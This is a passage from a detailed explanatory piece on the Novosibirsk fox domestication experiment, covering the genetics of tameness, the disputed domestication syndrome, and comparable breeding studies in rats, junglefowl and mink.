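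Another of the 168 genes, GRM3, codes for a glutamate receptor. About 70 percent of the copies of this gene in the tame line have a variant that changes one amino acid close to where glutamate binds. The researchers did not find this variant in aggressive or unselected foxes, so it was probably rare among the founders. If it started as one of the 260 copies in a herd of 130, the chance that drift would ever raise it to 70 percent was at most about 1 in 180. That would be strong evidence of selection if Wang and colleagues had tested only GRM3. But if even a tenth of the 31,000 variants started out that rare, drift could have raised up to 17 of them to 70 percent.

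Gene dropping can show that a variant spread faster than chance would explain, but not why. A harmless variant also spreads if it lies next to a favored one. Fertility and survival in a cage, as well as the breeders' choices, affected which foxes left offspring. The 168 genes therefore probably include neighbors of favored genes and some genes unrelated to tameness. SorCS1 is a stronger candidate than most because it also lies in a region that affected behavior in the crosses.

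### What more lines would add

The best way to separate selection from drift would have been to start several tame lines and several aggressive lines from the same farm foxes. Drift would have changed each line differently, so a variant that became common in every tame line and rare in every aggressive one would almost certainly affect behavior. Sequencing more foxes from the existing lines cannot make up for the lack of separate lines. Wang and colleagues found that their frequency differences agreed well with those from the genome project, with a correlation of 0.73, but both teams studied the same two lines. The agreement therefore confirms that the differences are real but doesn't show that selection caused them. The tame foxes in Norway cannot serve as an independent line either, because their ancestors came from the Novosibirsk line.

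Comparisons with other species are a partial substitute. Wang and colleagues note that genes for glutamate receptors also show signs of selection in dogs, cats and rabbits. However, there are many such genes, and the fox genome project found no significant excess of genes for glutamate signaling in its candidate regions. The comparison with rats is more specific. Wang and colleagues could check two of the four leading candidate genes from rats bred for tameness and aggression. One differed between the fox lines at a looser threshold than the researchers used for their main list, and the other narrowly missed that looser threshold.

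A better reference genome now makes it easier to narrow down the regions found so far. The 2018 genome was in 676,878 pieces, which the researchers had to arrange using the dog genome. Lopez Colom, O’Brien and colleagues (2025), in *The genome sequence of the red fox, Vulpes vulpes (Linnaeus, 1758)*, placed about 98 percent of a female fox's DNA on 17 chromosomes. They did not study tameness, but their sequence lets geneticists see which fox genes lie side by side in a region such as the one on chromosome 12. Geneticists would still need more hybrids in which exchanges between chromosomes had separated neighboring genes to find out which of those genes affects behavior.

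## Physical traits that came with tameness

Belyaev expected selection for tameness to change the foxes' bodies as well as their behavior. Some tame foxes have white patches, upturned tails or ears that stay floppy longer than usual. These traits belong to the domestication syndrome, a set of changes that many biologists think accompanies tameness in domestic animals. The fox experiment is the best-known evidence for the syndrome, but since 2019 several researchers have disputed whether selection for tameness caused the foxes' physical changes.

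If selecting for one trait changes another because the two share causes, the change in the second trait is called a correlated response. Two traits can also become common in the same breeding line without sharing any cause.

### How an unselected trait becomes common

In pleiotropy, one gene variant affects several traits. A variant might make a fox calmer and also slow the cells that color its fur. Selecting calm foxes would then make white patches more common, and the two traits would stay linked no matter how often breeders crossed the foxes with other stock.

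Linkage can produce the same pattern for many generations. A variant for calmness may lie beside a variant for white fur that has no effect on behavior, and parents usually pass neighboring genes on together. If the two are one centimorgan apart, about 60 percent of the original pairs would still be intact after 50 generations. Selecting calm foxes would then also spread white fur, but only because a founder happened to carry both variants on the same chromosome, so there would be much less reason to expect the same result in pigs or goats.

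A trait can become common through genetic drift, without any selection, or because breeders favor it without noticing. Belyaev's team knew which traits he expected and could see them when choosing parents. Lord and colleagues warn that this may have biased both the behavior scores and the choice of parents. The risk grew once most of the foxes were elite, because a breeder choosing among equally tame foxes might have picked one with a white patch.

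Tameness can also affect a trait directly. A fox that is excited to see people may hold its tail up even though the tail's anatomy hasn't changed.

### Destabilizing selection

Belyaev proposed that the physical changes arose because selection for tameness disturbed the hormones that regulate development, so that traits that had hardly varied in the wild began to vary. He called this destabilizing selection because its effect is the opposite of stabilizing selection, which often keeps a wild species uniform by removing animals that depart from the norm.

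*The "Domestication Syndrome" in Mammals* (Wilkins, Wrangham and Fitch, 2014) summarizes the explanation Belyaev published in 1979. He proposed that animals living under human protection have less stress, which changes their hormones and resets the activity of many genes. These changes would not alter the DNA sequence at first, but would become fixed in it over time. Both the tame and the unselected foxes lived in captivity, so protection alone cannot explain the differences between them. The tame foxes' own calmness would have to account for those differences.

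Trut and her colleagues later suggested that a single network of genes controls all the traits of the syndrome, and that selection changed the genes at the top of it. Wilkins and colleagues object that such a network would be larger than any that biologists had described. Changes near the top should also kill many embryos. Tame foxes do lose more pups before birth than ordinary farm foxes, but fewer than this explanation predicts.

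### The neural crest hypothesis

Wilkins and colleagues proposed a different common cause, involving neural crest cells. These cells form early in a mammal embryo's development, along the top of the tube in its back that becomes the brain and spinal cord, and then migrate through the body. Some become pigment cells, while others build the jaws, parts of the teeth, ear cartilage, or the core of the adrenal glands, which releases adrenaline and norepinephrine.

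Selection for tameness may favor foxes with small adrenal glands that respond weakly. If the glands are small because few neural crest cells reached them, fewer of these cells probably reached the skin, jaws and ears too. White patches would appear where the cells have farthest to travel, such as the paws and the middle of the belly. Ears with too little cartilage would droop. Wilkins and colleagues expect dozens of genes to contribute, each with a modest effect.

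Human disorders show that one mutation can affect several of these tissues. In Treacher Collins syndrome, a shortage of neural crest cells leaves people with small jaws and often malformed ears and teeth. Waardenburg syndrome can combine a white forelock with deafness and an unusually shaped skull. In mice, one mutation in a gene involved in Waardenburg syndrome produces a white belly patch and, in some crossbred mice, a shorter muzzle. These cases make the hypothesis plausible, but they don't show that the same mutations make an animal tame.

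The fox evidence only partly fits the neural crest hypothesis. According to Wilkins and colleagues, tame foxes have smaller adrenal glands even before birth. But the outer layer of the gland, which makes cortisol, does not develop from neural crest cells, so the hypothesis can explain the foxes' low cortisol only indirectly, for example through the influence of crest cells on neighboring tissue. Sánchez-Villagra, Geiger and Schneider (2016), in *The taming of the neural crest*, report that pigment cells migrate late into the areas that become white in tame foxes. The hypothesis predicts this delay, but they knew of no genetic evidence that foxes inherit it together with tameness.

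The evidence from gene studies is also weak. Wang and colleagues found Wnt3, Wnt4 and protocadherin among the genes that had changed in the fox lines, and cited them as support for the hypothesis. Johnsson, Henriksen and Wright (2021), in *The neural crest cell hypothesis*, replied that these genes have many functions, including in the brain, so selection for a calmer brain could change them without involving the neural crest. A direct test would compare neural crest cells in the embryos of domestic and wild animals, but Johnsson and colleagues noted that the proposed studies had not appeared.

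### Three requirements for a by-product of tameness

Wilkins and colleagues called the founding foxes "effectively wild" and concluded that selection for tameness alone had produced the whole domestication syndrome. But the founders descended from Canadian farm foxes, which undermines that conclusion, because traits that farm foxes already had may not have resulted from Belyaev's selection at all.

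Lord and colleagues therefore set three requirements for counting a trait as part of the syndrome. The trait must appear, or at least spread quickly, when selection for tameness begins. It must be significantly more common in selected animals than in unselected ones. Within the selected population, tamer animals must also be more likely to have it. They checked the foxes and seven other domestic mammals and found no species that met all three requirements.

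| Trait | Tame foxes | Unselected foxes | Known from Prince Edward Island farms |
|---|---|---|---|
| White patches | 12% | 1% | Yes |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% | Unknown |
| Delayed ear raising | 0.23% | 0.17% | Yes |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% | Yes |

Floppy ears, perhaps the most famous of these traits, are only slightly more common in the tame foxes than in the unselected ones. "Delayed ear raising" means that a pup's ears are still floppy after three weeks, and they may well stand up later. The tame line's family trees include 6,670 foxes. In a group of that size, about 15 would have the trait at the tame rate and about 11 at the unselected rate. Even if every fox were an independent case, researchers would need more than 40,000 in each group for a difference this small to be statistically significant.

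White patches and curled tails differ much more. Lord and colleagues note that the published sources do not report whether any of these differences is statistically significant. A significance test that treated each fox as independent would be misleading anyway, because the foxes in a line are related and one father can pass a white patch to many descendants.

Drift could have produced the difference in white patches. If patches appear only in foxes with two copies of a single variant, the variant would have to rise from 10 to about 35 percent of the gene's copies for patches to go from 1 to 12 percent of foxes. In a population with the tame line's effective size, drift typically shifts such a variant by about 14 percentage points in 40 generations. A rise of 25 points would be unusual, but not enough to rule out chance, especially since the researchers were watching several traits.

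The variants for white patches probably came from Canada. Breeders on Prince Edward Island deliberately selected for white markings and noticed that two white-marked parents sometimes had pups that held their heads tilted. Belyaev later described the same problem in his foxes, which suggests the two populations shared a genetic cause.

Selection for tameness could still have affected a trait that existed before the experiment. Tameness itself came from variants that the founders carried, and selection made it more common. White patches could likewise have been rare in the founders and then spread because they shared a cause with tameness. Whether they did depends mainly on the third requirement, and Lord and colleagues found no data on it for any of the physical traits.

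### White spots in crossbred rats

Crosses help to locate the genes for tameness, and they can also show whether two traits share a cause. If one genetic variant makes an animal both tame and spotted, the spotted grandchildren should be tamer on average than the plain ones.

When researchers crossed the tame and aggressive lines of rats bred at Belyaev's institute, rats with white spotting were no less fearful than the others. Johnsson and colleagues add that domestication traits in general were only weakly linked in the cross. This is good evidence against a single gene with a large effect on both coat and behavior. It is weaker evidence against the neural crest hypothesis, which involves many genes of small effect, because such a cross would fail to detect most of them.

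An association between tameness and physical traits in the first crosses wouldn't have shown that the same genes affected both, either. In crosses between chickens, variants for several domestication traits seemed at first to lie in the same places in the genome. After further generations of crossing, the researchers found that the variants were separate but close together, so the apparent pleiotropy (one variant affecting several traits) was in fact linkage (neighboring variants being inherited together).

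The same test could be done in foxes by checking whether the filmed hybrids with white patches are friendlier than their siblings. According to Lord and colleagues, the mapping studies of these foxes did not examine this. The tame line is less useful for the test because nearly all its foxes now score near the top.

### Tails and breeding seasons

Foxes normally let their tails hang and raise them when they are excited. About a tenth of the tame foxes carry theirs curved and upright. These foxes may just be excited more often, since people are usually present when anyone looks at their tails. Filming the same foxes with nobody in sight would help show whether their posture depends on people, and an X-ray could show whether the bones differ.

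The breeding season matters more because Belyaev's question about domestication began with the dog's two litters a year. Wild foxes mate once a year, during about a week between December and March. Selection lengthened this season for 16 percent of foxes in the tame line. But no vixen matched the dog by producing two viable litters in one year, and no pups survived from matings outside the normal season.

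Longer seasons also occurred on Prince Edward Island. At one farm in 1913, breeding began on March 12 and ended on June 4, and a 1922 report describes a vixen that bred twice in a season after losing her first litter. Those farms kept pairs together. Modern farms house males and females separately and decide when to bring them together, which makes the natural season hard to measure, so comparisons between the two kinds of farm are rough.

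In this case there is some evidence about individual foxes. An early study from the experiment found that less fearful foxes bred earlier, and that a fox that became more fearful with age stopped breeding early. Lord and colleagues suggest that chronic stress was holding back reproduction in the other foxes, so they regard the longer breeding season as a direct result of reduced fear, not a separate trait of the syndrome. It is still a physical effect of selecting for tameness, and it is close to what Belyaev predicted about hormones. The tame foxes also reached sexual maturity about a month earlier than unselected ones. This might have a similar explanation, although nobody has shown that the tamest foxes mature first.

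### Skulls and brain size

A 1991 study by Trut and two colleagues found that facial measurements differed by only 1 or 2 percent between tame and unselected foxes. In tame males, for example, the face was about 1.3 millimeters wider at the cheekbones. Popular accounts often describe the tame foxes as having shorter snouts and wider faces, like dogs, and much of the evidence for this comes from that study.

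Kistner, Zink and colleagues (2021) added the missing comparison with wild foxes in *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*. They measured the skulls of 30 tame, 23 unselected and 20 wild foxes. Nearly all the wild foxes came from eastern Canada, where the farmed foxes originated, and most died between 1894 and 1900.

The skulls of tame and unselected farmed foxes differed slightly in shape from each other but much more from those of wild foxes. The researchers recorded the positions of 29 points on the left side of each skull. A computer then shifted, rotated and scaled the sets of points until they matched as closely as possible. The remaining distance measures the difference in shape. It was 0.0145 between tame and unselected foxes, 0.0351 between unselected and wild foxes, and 0.0391 between tame and wild foxes.

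Direct measurements did not support the idea that the tame foxes had developed doglike faces. Relative to skull size, their snouts were 0.5 percent longer than those of unselected foxes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.7 percent shorter to 1.7 percent longer. Their faces were about 1 percent narrower, but this difference could also be due to chance. The study was small, but selection for tameness is unlikely to have shortened the snout by even 1 percent.

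Biologists often include smaller brains in the domestication syndrome. Wilkins and colleagues cite reductions of about 35 percent in pigs and 20 percent in mink, but only 2 percent in the tame foxes. Kistner and colleagues filled fox skulls with plastic beads to measure the space for the brain. Relative to skull size, this space was about 7 percent larger in wild foxes than in tame or unselected farm foxes, which differed from each other by only 0.2 percent. If fox brains shrank in captivity, they apparently did so before Belyaev's selection or for reasons that affected both farmed groups.

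Kistner and colleagues can't rule out that fur farmers changed the foxes' skulls before 1959 by unintentionally selecting for tameness. But Belyaev's team then selected far more strictly for tameness and changed behavior greatly, with hardly any further effect on the skull. Other causes of the earlier changes are at least as likely, including the small number of foxes that founded the Canadian farms, or a farm diet that changed how the foxes chewed.

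### The replies to Lord and colleagues

Lord and colleagues' article drew several critical letters in 2020, an exchange that Gleeson and Wilson (2023) describe in *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome*. Trut and two colleagues defended the experiment's rigor and findings in a letter, and in its title they called Belyaev's foxes "a far cry" from those of Prince Edward Island. The archaeologist Melinda Zeder, in *Straw Foxes* (2020), argued that signs of the syndrome in the founding foxes cannot refute its existence.

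Zeder is right that if farm life had already made the Canadian foxes partly domestic, we would expect them to show some of the syndrome. But her argument does not make the fox experiment evidence that selection for tameness causes the syndrome, because the traits had appeared without the experiment's selection. Lord and her coauthors answered both letters in *Reply to Zeder and Trut et al* (2020), stressing that the experiment began with a few unusually friendly foxes. Any other genetic variants those foxes carried could have become common in the line by chance.

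In *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* (2020), Wright, Henriksen and Johnsson accept some of the criticism of the fox experiment but defend the syndrome. They agree with Lord and colleagues that there is little evidence for pleiotropy. However, they argue that Lord and colleagues' requirements are too strict and exclude traits that nearly all domestic animals share. They would define the syndrome by what the animals look like and how they behave, whatever the cause, which would give a small core of changes in behavior, body size, brain size and color.

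This disagreement is partly about definitions. Lord and colleagues ask whether tameness brings other traits with it, while Wright and colleagues ask whether domestic animals resemble one another. Domestic animals could resemble one another because people changed their food, mates and predators in similar ways, even if tameness caused none of the similarities.

Lord, Larson and Karlsson, in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome*, argue that many of the brain comparisons use the wrong wild animals. One compares domestic horses with Przewalski's horses, which recent genetic work identifies as feral descendants of early domestic horses. Another compares alpacas with guanacos, though alpacas descend from vicuñas. They conclude that increased tameness is the only trait domestic animals share, and that this is because people define domestic animals partly by their tameness. These objections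 show that the evidence is poor, but they don't show that brains stayed the same size. Even if the core syndrome is real, the foxes are weak evidence that tameness causes it, since their brains hardly changed under Belyaev's selection.

Despite the criticism, *The domestication of the larynx*, which favors the neural crest hypothesis, still cites the foxes as strong evidence that selection for tameness changes unselected traits. It mentions white spots, floppy ears and curly tails that appeared within six generations. Two of these three traits already occurred on Canadian farms, so their appearance alone proves little. ScienceAlert quotes Sánchez-Villagra as saying that details of the experiment "have never been fully published," which makes the argument hard to settle from the existing records.

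### Disrupted reproduction

Gleeson and Wilson agree that domestic animals share a variable set of traits, but they doubt that a common gene or cell type is needed to explain them. They argue that captivity changes which animals reproduce, and that these changes are similar across species. Males no longer have to defeat rivals or attract females, so selection stops favoring large horns, big teeth or conspicuous signals. Food is plentiful and predators are absent. Females have to breed despite the stress of living near people, which favors those with milder stress responses.

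As evidence, they cite an experiment that the American biologist Helen King began with wild gray rats. At first only six of 20 captured females bred, and most neglected or destroyed their litters. King gave some pups to tame albino foster mothers to keep the colony going. Over 25 generations the rats became more fertile than wild ones and lost their fear of people, although King never selected them for tameness. Some had white markings, and a mutation produced stubby tails.

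The rats developed traits of the syndrome without deliberate selection for tameness, but captivity may have selected for it anyway, because the calmest females probably left the most young. Inbreeding in a small colony could also have exposed rare color variants that the wild rats carried without showing, even if those variants gave the animals no advantage.

For the foxes, this explanation works best for the changes that came before 1959. The early Canadian farmers, like King, struggled to get captive females to breed and raise their young. It would also explain why some traits of the syndrome occur in the aggressive line too, according to Gleeson and Wilson. But it can't easily explain why white patches are more common in tame foxes than in unselected ones, because both groups live in captivity and people choose the mates in both. That difference would have to come from drift, the breeders'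 preferences or a real link with tameness.

### Tameness without white patches

The dispute weakens Belyaev's claim that selecting for tameness produces a predictable set of physical changes. Such selection probably still has some physical effects, especially on the timing of reproduction, which depends on hormones. The foxes provide almost no evidence that it produces floppy ears or doglike skulls.

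The evidence that the foxes' behavior changed does not depend on this claim. Lord and colleagues accept that the tame foxes inherit differences in social development, including the age at which pups readily form bonds, and they call the experiment a powerful study of behavioral genetics. The fostering, handling and hormone studies compared how foxes of different ancestry react to people, and none used coat color or skull shape as evidence of tameness.

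Most tame foxes do not have the physical traits. If 12 percent of a herd has white patches and at least 70 percent is elite, more than four out of five elite foxes have no patches.

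## Why selection on behavior changed temperament

The breeders in Novosibirsk could judge a fox's temperament only from a few minutes of behavior in a test, yet the foxes they bred were also calmer with people outside the test and had a weaker hormonal response to handling. Selection on a test score does not always have this effect, and experiments on other animals help show which conditions produced it in the foxes.

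### Five premises

One can set out the explanation as an argument with five premises:

1. The founding foxes differed in temperament, and part of the difference was heritable.
2. The test provoked the very reaction that the breeders wanted to change.
3. Foxes had little heritable ability to recognize the test and restrain themselves only there.
4. Selection acted on what foxes inherit, not on lessons they learned in the test.
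5. Selection was strong and lasted for decades.

If all five hold, breeding from the best scorers should have changed temperament, because no other inherited difference could have raised the scores as much.

Trut's team came close to testing the first premise when it estimated that genes explain 35 percent of the variation in defensive behavior. But the estimate describes behavior toward an experimenter, and a heritable habit of freezing could have produced the same number. It therefore shows only that something behind the behavior was heritable, and we have to infer that this was temperament from how the foxes behaved elsewhere.

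The second premise is well supported for reactions to a person at the cage. About nine in ten farm foxes reacted with aggression, fear or both, so the test brought out what the breeders wanted to remove. But the provocation was mild and predictable, so a fox that would bite only to defend its pups might never have shown this in the test. Pushinka's outburst at the night guard also happened in a situation that no breeder had tested.

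Selection can go wrong when the test doesn't provoke the reaction breeders need to select against. *A Hypothesis and Review of the Relationship between Selection for Improved Production* describes researchers who put rats in a brightly lit runway and bred from those that moved around a lot and defecated little, both signs of low fear. The resulting rats were more aggressive than rats bred for timidity. Nothing in the runway gave a rat a reason to attack, so the breeders could not select against aggression, and it rose along with boldness. The Novosibirsk test revealed both fear and aggression, and a fox had to show little of either to score well.

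The third premise is mostly an inference, because nobody has tested it directly. To mask, a fox needs a cue that distinguishes the test from the rest of its life. Foxes can tell familiar people from strangers, so they could probably have learned to recognize an experimenter with a glove or a stick. But the test closely resembled the foxes' other encounters with people, who also came to the cage and opened it. A fox that kept still whenever a hand came in would have behaved well with its keepers too, and only an unfamiliar place, such as a house, would have revealed that it was restraining itself.

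There are two reasons to doubt the third premise. First, crosses between the tame and aggressive lines linked different steps of a four-minute test to mostly different regions of the genome. Foxes may therefore inherit tendencies that matter only in narrow circumstances, as masking requires. Second, domestication itself may improve restraint. According to *Human Social Evolution*, dogs show more inhibitory control than wolves in dealing with humans and are better at giving up an immediate reward for a later one. The same comparison covers tame foxes, but under emotional control it lists only that they explore more as they age and have much less cortisol, neither of which measures restraint.

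Researchers could test the foxes' self-control by putting food behind a transparent barrier and recording whether a fox pushes straight at it or holds back and walks around. If tame foxes did much better than unselected foxes, selection would probably have improved their general self-control. If they did no better, restraint would be a less likely explanation of their tameness, although a fox could still have an inhibition specific to biting people.

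The evidence for the fourth premise is better. Pups did not inherit what their parents learned from being tested, and the embryo transfers suggest that they did not learn their behavior from their mothers either. The main complication is that tame foxes may have inherited a readiness to learn that people are harmless, in which case the breeders also selected for quick learning.

Inheritance might also involve more than DNA sequence. Cells attach small chemical groups to DNA in a process called methylation, which can change how active a gene is. *Human Social Evolution* cites a study of junglefowl in which five generations of selection on fear changed methylation in 22 regions of the genome in hypothalamus cells. If parents can pass on such marks, a frightened mother might have more fearful chicks for non-genetic reasons. The methylation changes could equally result from ordinary genetic differences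 between the lines, and neither possibility suggests that the animals were masking.

The fifth premise is based on breeding records, which show that few foxes became parents. But strong selection will increase any heritable trait that produces a good score, including restraint.

### A model with two routes to a good score

The third premise affects the outcome most, and a small extension of the breeder's equation shows why. Suppose a fox's score is the sum of three parts: an inherited calm disposition that affects behavior everywhere, an inherited restraint that works only in the test, and everything else, including experience and luck.

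Let the total variance of the scores be 1, so that one unit is one standard deviation. Suppose inherited differences in disposition contribute 0.30 of the variance, inherited differences in restraint contribute 0.05, and the two are uncorrelated. Their sum of 0.35 matches Trut's estimate, but the split is invented for illustration.

Parents chosen as strictly as in the 1990s score 1.73 standard deviations above average. Because disposition contributes 0.30 of the variance, a fox that scores one unit above average has an inherited disposition that is, on average, 0.30 units better. The same reasoning applies to restraint, so the expected gains per generation are:

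Disposition: 1.73 × 0.30 = 0.52

Restraint: 1.73 × 0.05 = 0.09

The two gains add up to the 0.61 that the breeder's equation predicts. If the variances are swapped, the total is still 0.61, but disposition gains only 0.09 and restraint gains 0.52, so selection produces mostly masking. The breeders would see scores rise at the same speed in both cases.

The two qualities might also be correlated. For example, foxes with a strong urge to bite could tend to inherit more restraint, because ancestors with the urge but no restraint did badly in captivity. The lower half of the table shows results for a genetic correlation of −0.5 between a calm disposition and restraint, with the total variance still at 1.

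| Variance from disposition | Variance from restraint | Genetic correlation | Gain in disposition | Gain in restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.09 |
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| 0.30 | 0.05 | −0.5 | 0.41 | −0.02 |
| 0.05 | 0.30 | −0.5 | −0.02 | 0.41 |

In the last row, the foxes' disposition gets slightly worse while their scores improve. In the third row, which may be closer to the real foxes, selection improves disposition and slightly weakens restraint.

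Stricter selection does not change these proportions. If the breeders had kept the best 30 percent of each sex, the intensity would have been 1.16 and the uncorrelated gains 0.35 and 0.06, still a ratio of about six to one. The strength and duration of selection therefore determine how far a population changes, but not which quality changes.

Selecting for more generations could even increase the share of progress that is masking. If selection used up most of the inherited variation in disposition, leaving only 0.05, but did not reduce the variation in restraint, half of all further progress would be masking. The Novosibirsk breeders partly avoided this by adding higher classes as the foxes improved, because those classes required friendliness, which restraint alone does little to produce.

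In the model, masking should show up when the foxes meet people in a place where their restraint no longer works. If scores have risen by 3.5 standard deviations, the foxes keep 3.0 of that gain there in the first row of the table and only 0.5 in the second. Nobody has measured the foxes' behavior outside the test on the same scale as their scores. But a population that had kept only a seventh of its improvement should look much like unselected foxes when held by a stranger, and the hormone studies found a clear difference between selected and unselected foxes in that situation.

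### Rats from a wild population

Belyaev's institute began breeding its tame and aggressive lines of gray rats in 1972. The Molecular Ecologist's *From cats to rats* (2014) reports that the breeders select the tamest or most aggressive 30 percent of each generation, and that the lines had reached about 64 generations by 2014. In the glove test they use, an experimenter puts a gloved hand into the cage and observes the rat's response.

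The rats descend from wild-caught animals, so selection on a short test can produce tameness even in stock that farmers have not already made easier to keep. Selection was milder than in the foxes, but the rats bred faster, at about 1.5 generations a year, which made up for some of the difference. *A Comparison of Brain Gene Expression Levels in Domesticated and Wild Animals* describes the tame rats as extremely tolerant of handling, while the aggressive rats attack fiercely when anyone tries to handle them.

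When researchers exchanged newborns between the lines, they found that the mothers' care was not a major influence on tameness, as the fourth premise requires. Some evidence also comes from outside the glove test. *Heritability and Genetic Correlations of Fear-Related Behaviour in Red Junglefowl* (Agnvall, Jöngren and colleagues, 2012) cites earlier work in which tame rats were less anxious in an open field, an empty arena that rats usually find frightening. If the tame rats had merely been restraining themselves when they saw a glove, they should have been as anxious in the arena as other rats.

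Gene activity in the rats' brains is less helpful. Chadaeva, Kozhemyakina and colleagues (2024), in *A Principal Components Analysis and Functional Annotation of Differentially Expressed Genes*, combined results from four brain regions of rats from about the 90th generation and listed 112 genes whose activity differed between the lines, seven of them in all four regions. Each gene that differed in several regions was more active in the same line in all of those regions, which points to inherited differences, as in the foxes. The list can't show whether the tame rats have less fear or more control over it. Many of these differences could also be due to chance, because the rats, like the foxes, have only one line of each kind.

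Unlike the rat and fox experiments, an experiment on mice used replicate selected groups. *Increased abundance of Limosilactobacillus reuteri in the gut* (2026) reports tests of 20 mice from each of four groups after 27 generations, two bred to approach a human hand and two unselected. Both selected groups touched the hand for longer than their most closely related unselected groups, so chance in a single line is an unlikely explanation. The researchers separately recorded whether a mouse approached a hand, whether it accepted being touched and how long it stayed on a palm, which helps to distinguish seeking contact from tolerating it.

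### Junglefowl bred for low fear of humans

Researchers at Linköping University in Sweden have bred red junglefowl, the main ancestor of the domestic chicken, for low or high fear of people. They also gave the birds many tests that they did not use for selection, which makes the experiment unusually informative about how widely such selection changes an animal.

Agnvall and colleagues started with 99 birds, bred by crossing two captive populations for two generations to increase genetic variation. At 12 weeks, each bird stood alone in the dark in a three-meter arena, with a person at one end. When the light came on, the person scored the bird's behavior every ten seconds, moved closer after each minute and finally touched it. Scores ran from 20 for a relaxed bird to 100 for an extremely frightened one. A bird that stood completely still scored 100, the same as one that tried to escape, so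 freezing was not counted as calm. Two observers largely agreed on the scores, with a correlation of 0.83.

The heritability of the score was 0.17, about half of Trut's estimate for the foxes. The researchers began by breeding from the most fearful and least fearful 27 percent. At that intensity, the breeder's equation predicts a gain of about 0.2 standard deviations per generation, a third of the figure for the foxes, so progress was hard to see. In the second selected generation, the low-fear birds averaged 57.7 and the high-fear birds 54.2, the reverse of the intended order. Agnvall and colleagues nonetheless reported progress based on breeding values, which are estimates of the inherited part of each bird's score, calculated from its own score and those of its relatives.

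Agnvall and Jensen (2016), in *Effects of Divergent Selection for Fear of Humans on Behaviour*, tested 112 birds after five generations of selection. They reported average fear scores of 2.5 in the low-fear line, 3.2 in unselected birds and 3.6 in the high-fear line. These scores appear to use the earlier scale divided by 20. Birds from all the lines lived together in the same pens, so differences in housing or care cannot explain the result. If anything, living with frightened birds may have made the low-fear line more nervous.

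Most other behavior had hardly changed. The lines did not differ in how they foraged or in tonic immobility, the motionless state a chicken enters when held on its back. Overall, they did not differ in how they moved around an open arena. They did differ in how often they stood alert after a model hawk passed overhead, and Agnvall and Jensen suggest that fear of humans may be part of a general wariness of predators. This is weak evidence, because they plotted 12 measures besides fear of humans. If those measures were independent and selection had affected none of them, at least one would still have a 46 percent chance of appearing significant.

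In the earlier study, Agnvall and colleagues had predicted wider effects. They estimated a genetic correlation of 0.95 between fear of humans and the number of pecks at hidden food, so foraging should have changed quickly. But the standard error was 0.53, so the true correlation could have been almost anything from zero upward. Estimates this imprecise can't reliably predict what else selection will change.

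Katajamaa and Jensen (2020), in *Tameness correlates with domestication related traits in a Red Junglefowl intercross*, crossed birds from the eighth generation of each line and studied their descendants. Descendants with less fear of humans were more active in an open arena, which suggests less fear in general. Crossing breaks up many accidental combinations of genes, so this correlation is better evidence of a shared cause than a difference between two lines. Less fearful females also got used to frightening events faster, which supports the complication with the fourth premise, that selection may favor birds that quickly learn a situation is safe.

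The birds can't have learned every difference between the lines from the fear test. *Selection for tameness alters play-like behaviour in red junglefowl* (2025) compared 38 low-fear and 75 high-fear chicks from generations 13 and 14. The two groups played differently, even though the study ended when the chicks were seven and a half weeks old, more than a month before their first fear test.

In *Selection for Reduced Fear of Humans Changes Intra-Specific Social Behavior*, Gjøen and Jensen (2021) watched 32 chickens in small groups in an undisturbed enclosure. After ten generations of selection, the low-fear birds had more conflicts with one another than the high-fear birds, and their males crowed more and kept farther from the group. The breeders had tested each bird with a human and no other chickens, so they could not select against fighting among chickens. Like the runway rats, these birds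 show that selection changes the disposition a test exposes and may leave others unchanged or make them worse.

### Mink and the removal of a symptom

Mink breeders often assess temperament with a stick test. *Benefits of a Ball and Chain* describes a version in which a person pushes a stick partway into the cage and puts the mink in one of four classes. A fearful mink retreats or stays at the back, a curious one approaches and touches the stick, an aggressive one bites hard and does not let go, and an unresponsive one does none of these within 30 seconds. The unresponsive class is useful because it separates mink that merely do nothing from those confident enough to approach.

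Selecting mink for their reactions to people has made them tamer. Agnvall and Jensen list mink with foxes and rats as species in which tameness increased rapidly, and *A Hypothesis and Review of the Relationship between Selection for Improved Production* reports that mink bred for confidence with humans also explored more. The practical benefit on farms is less certain. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* calls for more research on whether breeding calmer animals and handling them better would substantially reduce the stress of handling.

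Mink also show how selection could remove a symptom and leave its cause. Many caged mink repeat the same movements, such as pacing along the wire. People usually take this stereotyped behavior as a sign of poor welfare, so a breeder might want to choose mink that don't do it. Hansen and Jeppesen (2006), in *Temperament, stereotypies and anticipatory behaviour as measures of welfare in mink*, observed 290 one-year-old females 54 times each. The 73 that never performed stereotyped behavior were more often fearful in the stick test (38.4 percent) than the others (22.6 percent).

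About 27 percent of all the females were fearful. A breeder who kept only the 73 without stereotypies would have raised the share of fearful mothers to 38 percent. Some of these mink may have stayed in their nest boxes out of fear. If the association is partly genetic, the next generation would pace less and fear people more.

In *Selection against stereotypic behaviour may have contradictory consequences*, Svendsen, Hansen and colleagues compared 132 mink from a line bred for low stereotypy with 139 from a line bred for high stereotypy. The low-stereotypy line performed fewer stereotypies (repetitive behaviors such as pacing), so the behavior is heritable and selection can reduce it. But fewer stereotypies need not mean better welfare, because whether a mink paces is a poor measure of how distressed it is. The stick test is a better measure because it confronts the mink with something that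 frightens or angers it.

### Otters that would not breed

Trut's group also tried to domesticate wild river otters, but the attempt failed at an earlier stage because only eight of the 50 animals bred. An otter's temperament may well be as heritable as a fox's, but the breeders had no real choice of parents. If breeders have to use every animal that breeds, they can't select parents by their scores.

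Natural selection would still have acted, because the eight that bred in captivity were probably among the calmer animals. But a population with eight parents loses at least a sixteenth of its genetic variation in one generation, and more if one male fathers most of the young. A few generations like that would have removed much of the variation needed for later selection. The fox breeders never had this problem, because fur farmers had for decades kept the foxes that would breed in a cage.

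### Humans as the hard case

According to the self-domestication hypothesis, humans became less aggressive through a process like domestication, but without a breeder. In *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression*, Wrangham (2019) argues that over the last 300,000 years *Homo sapiens* experienced more intense selection against reactive aggression than other human species did. Reactive aggression is an impulsive response to a threat or insult. Wrangham thinks that humans are as prone as chimpanzees to proactive aggression, which is planned and serves a purpose.

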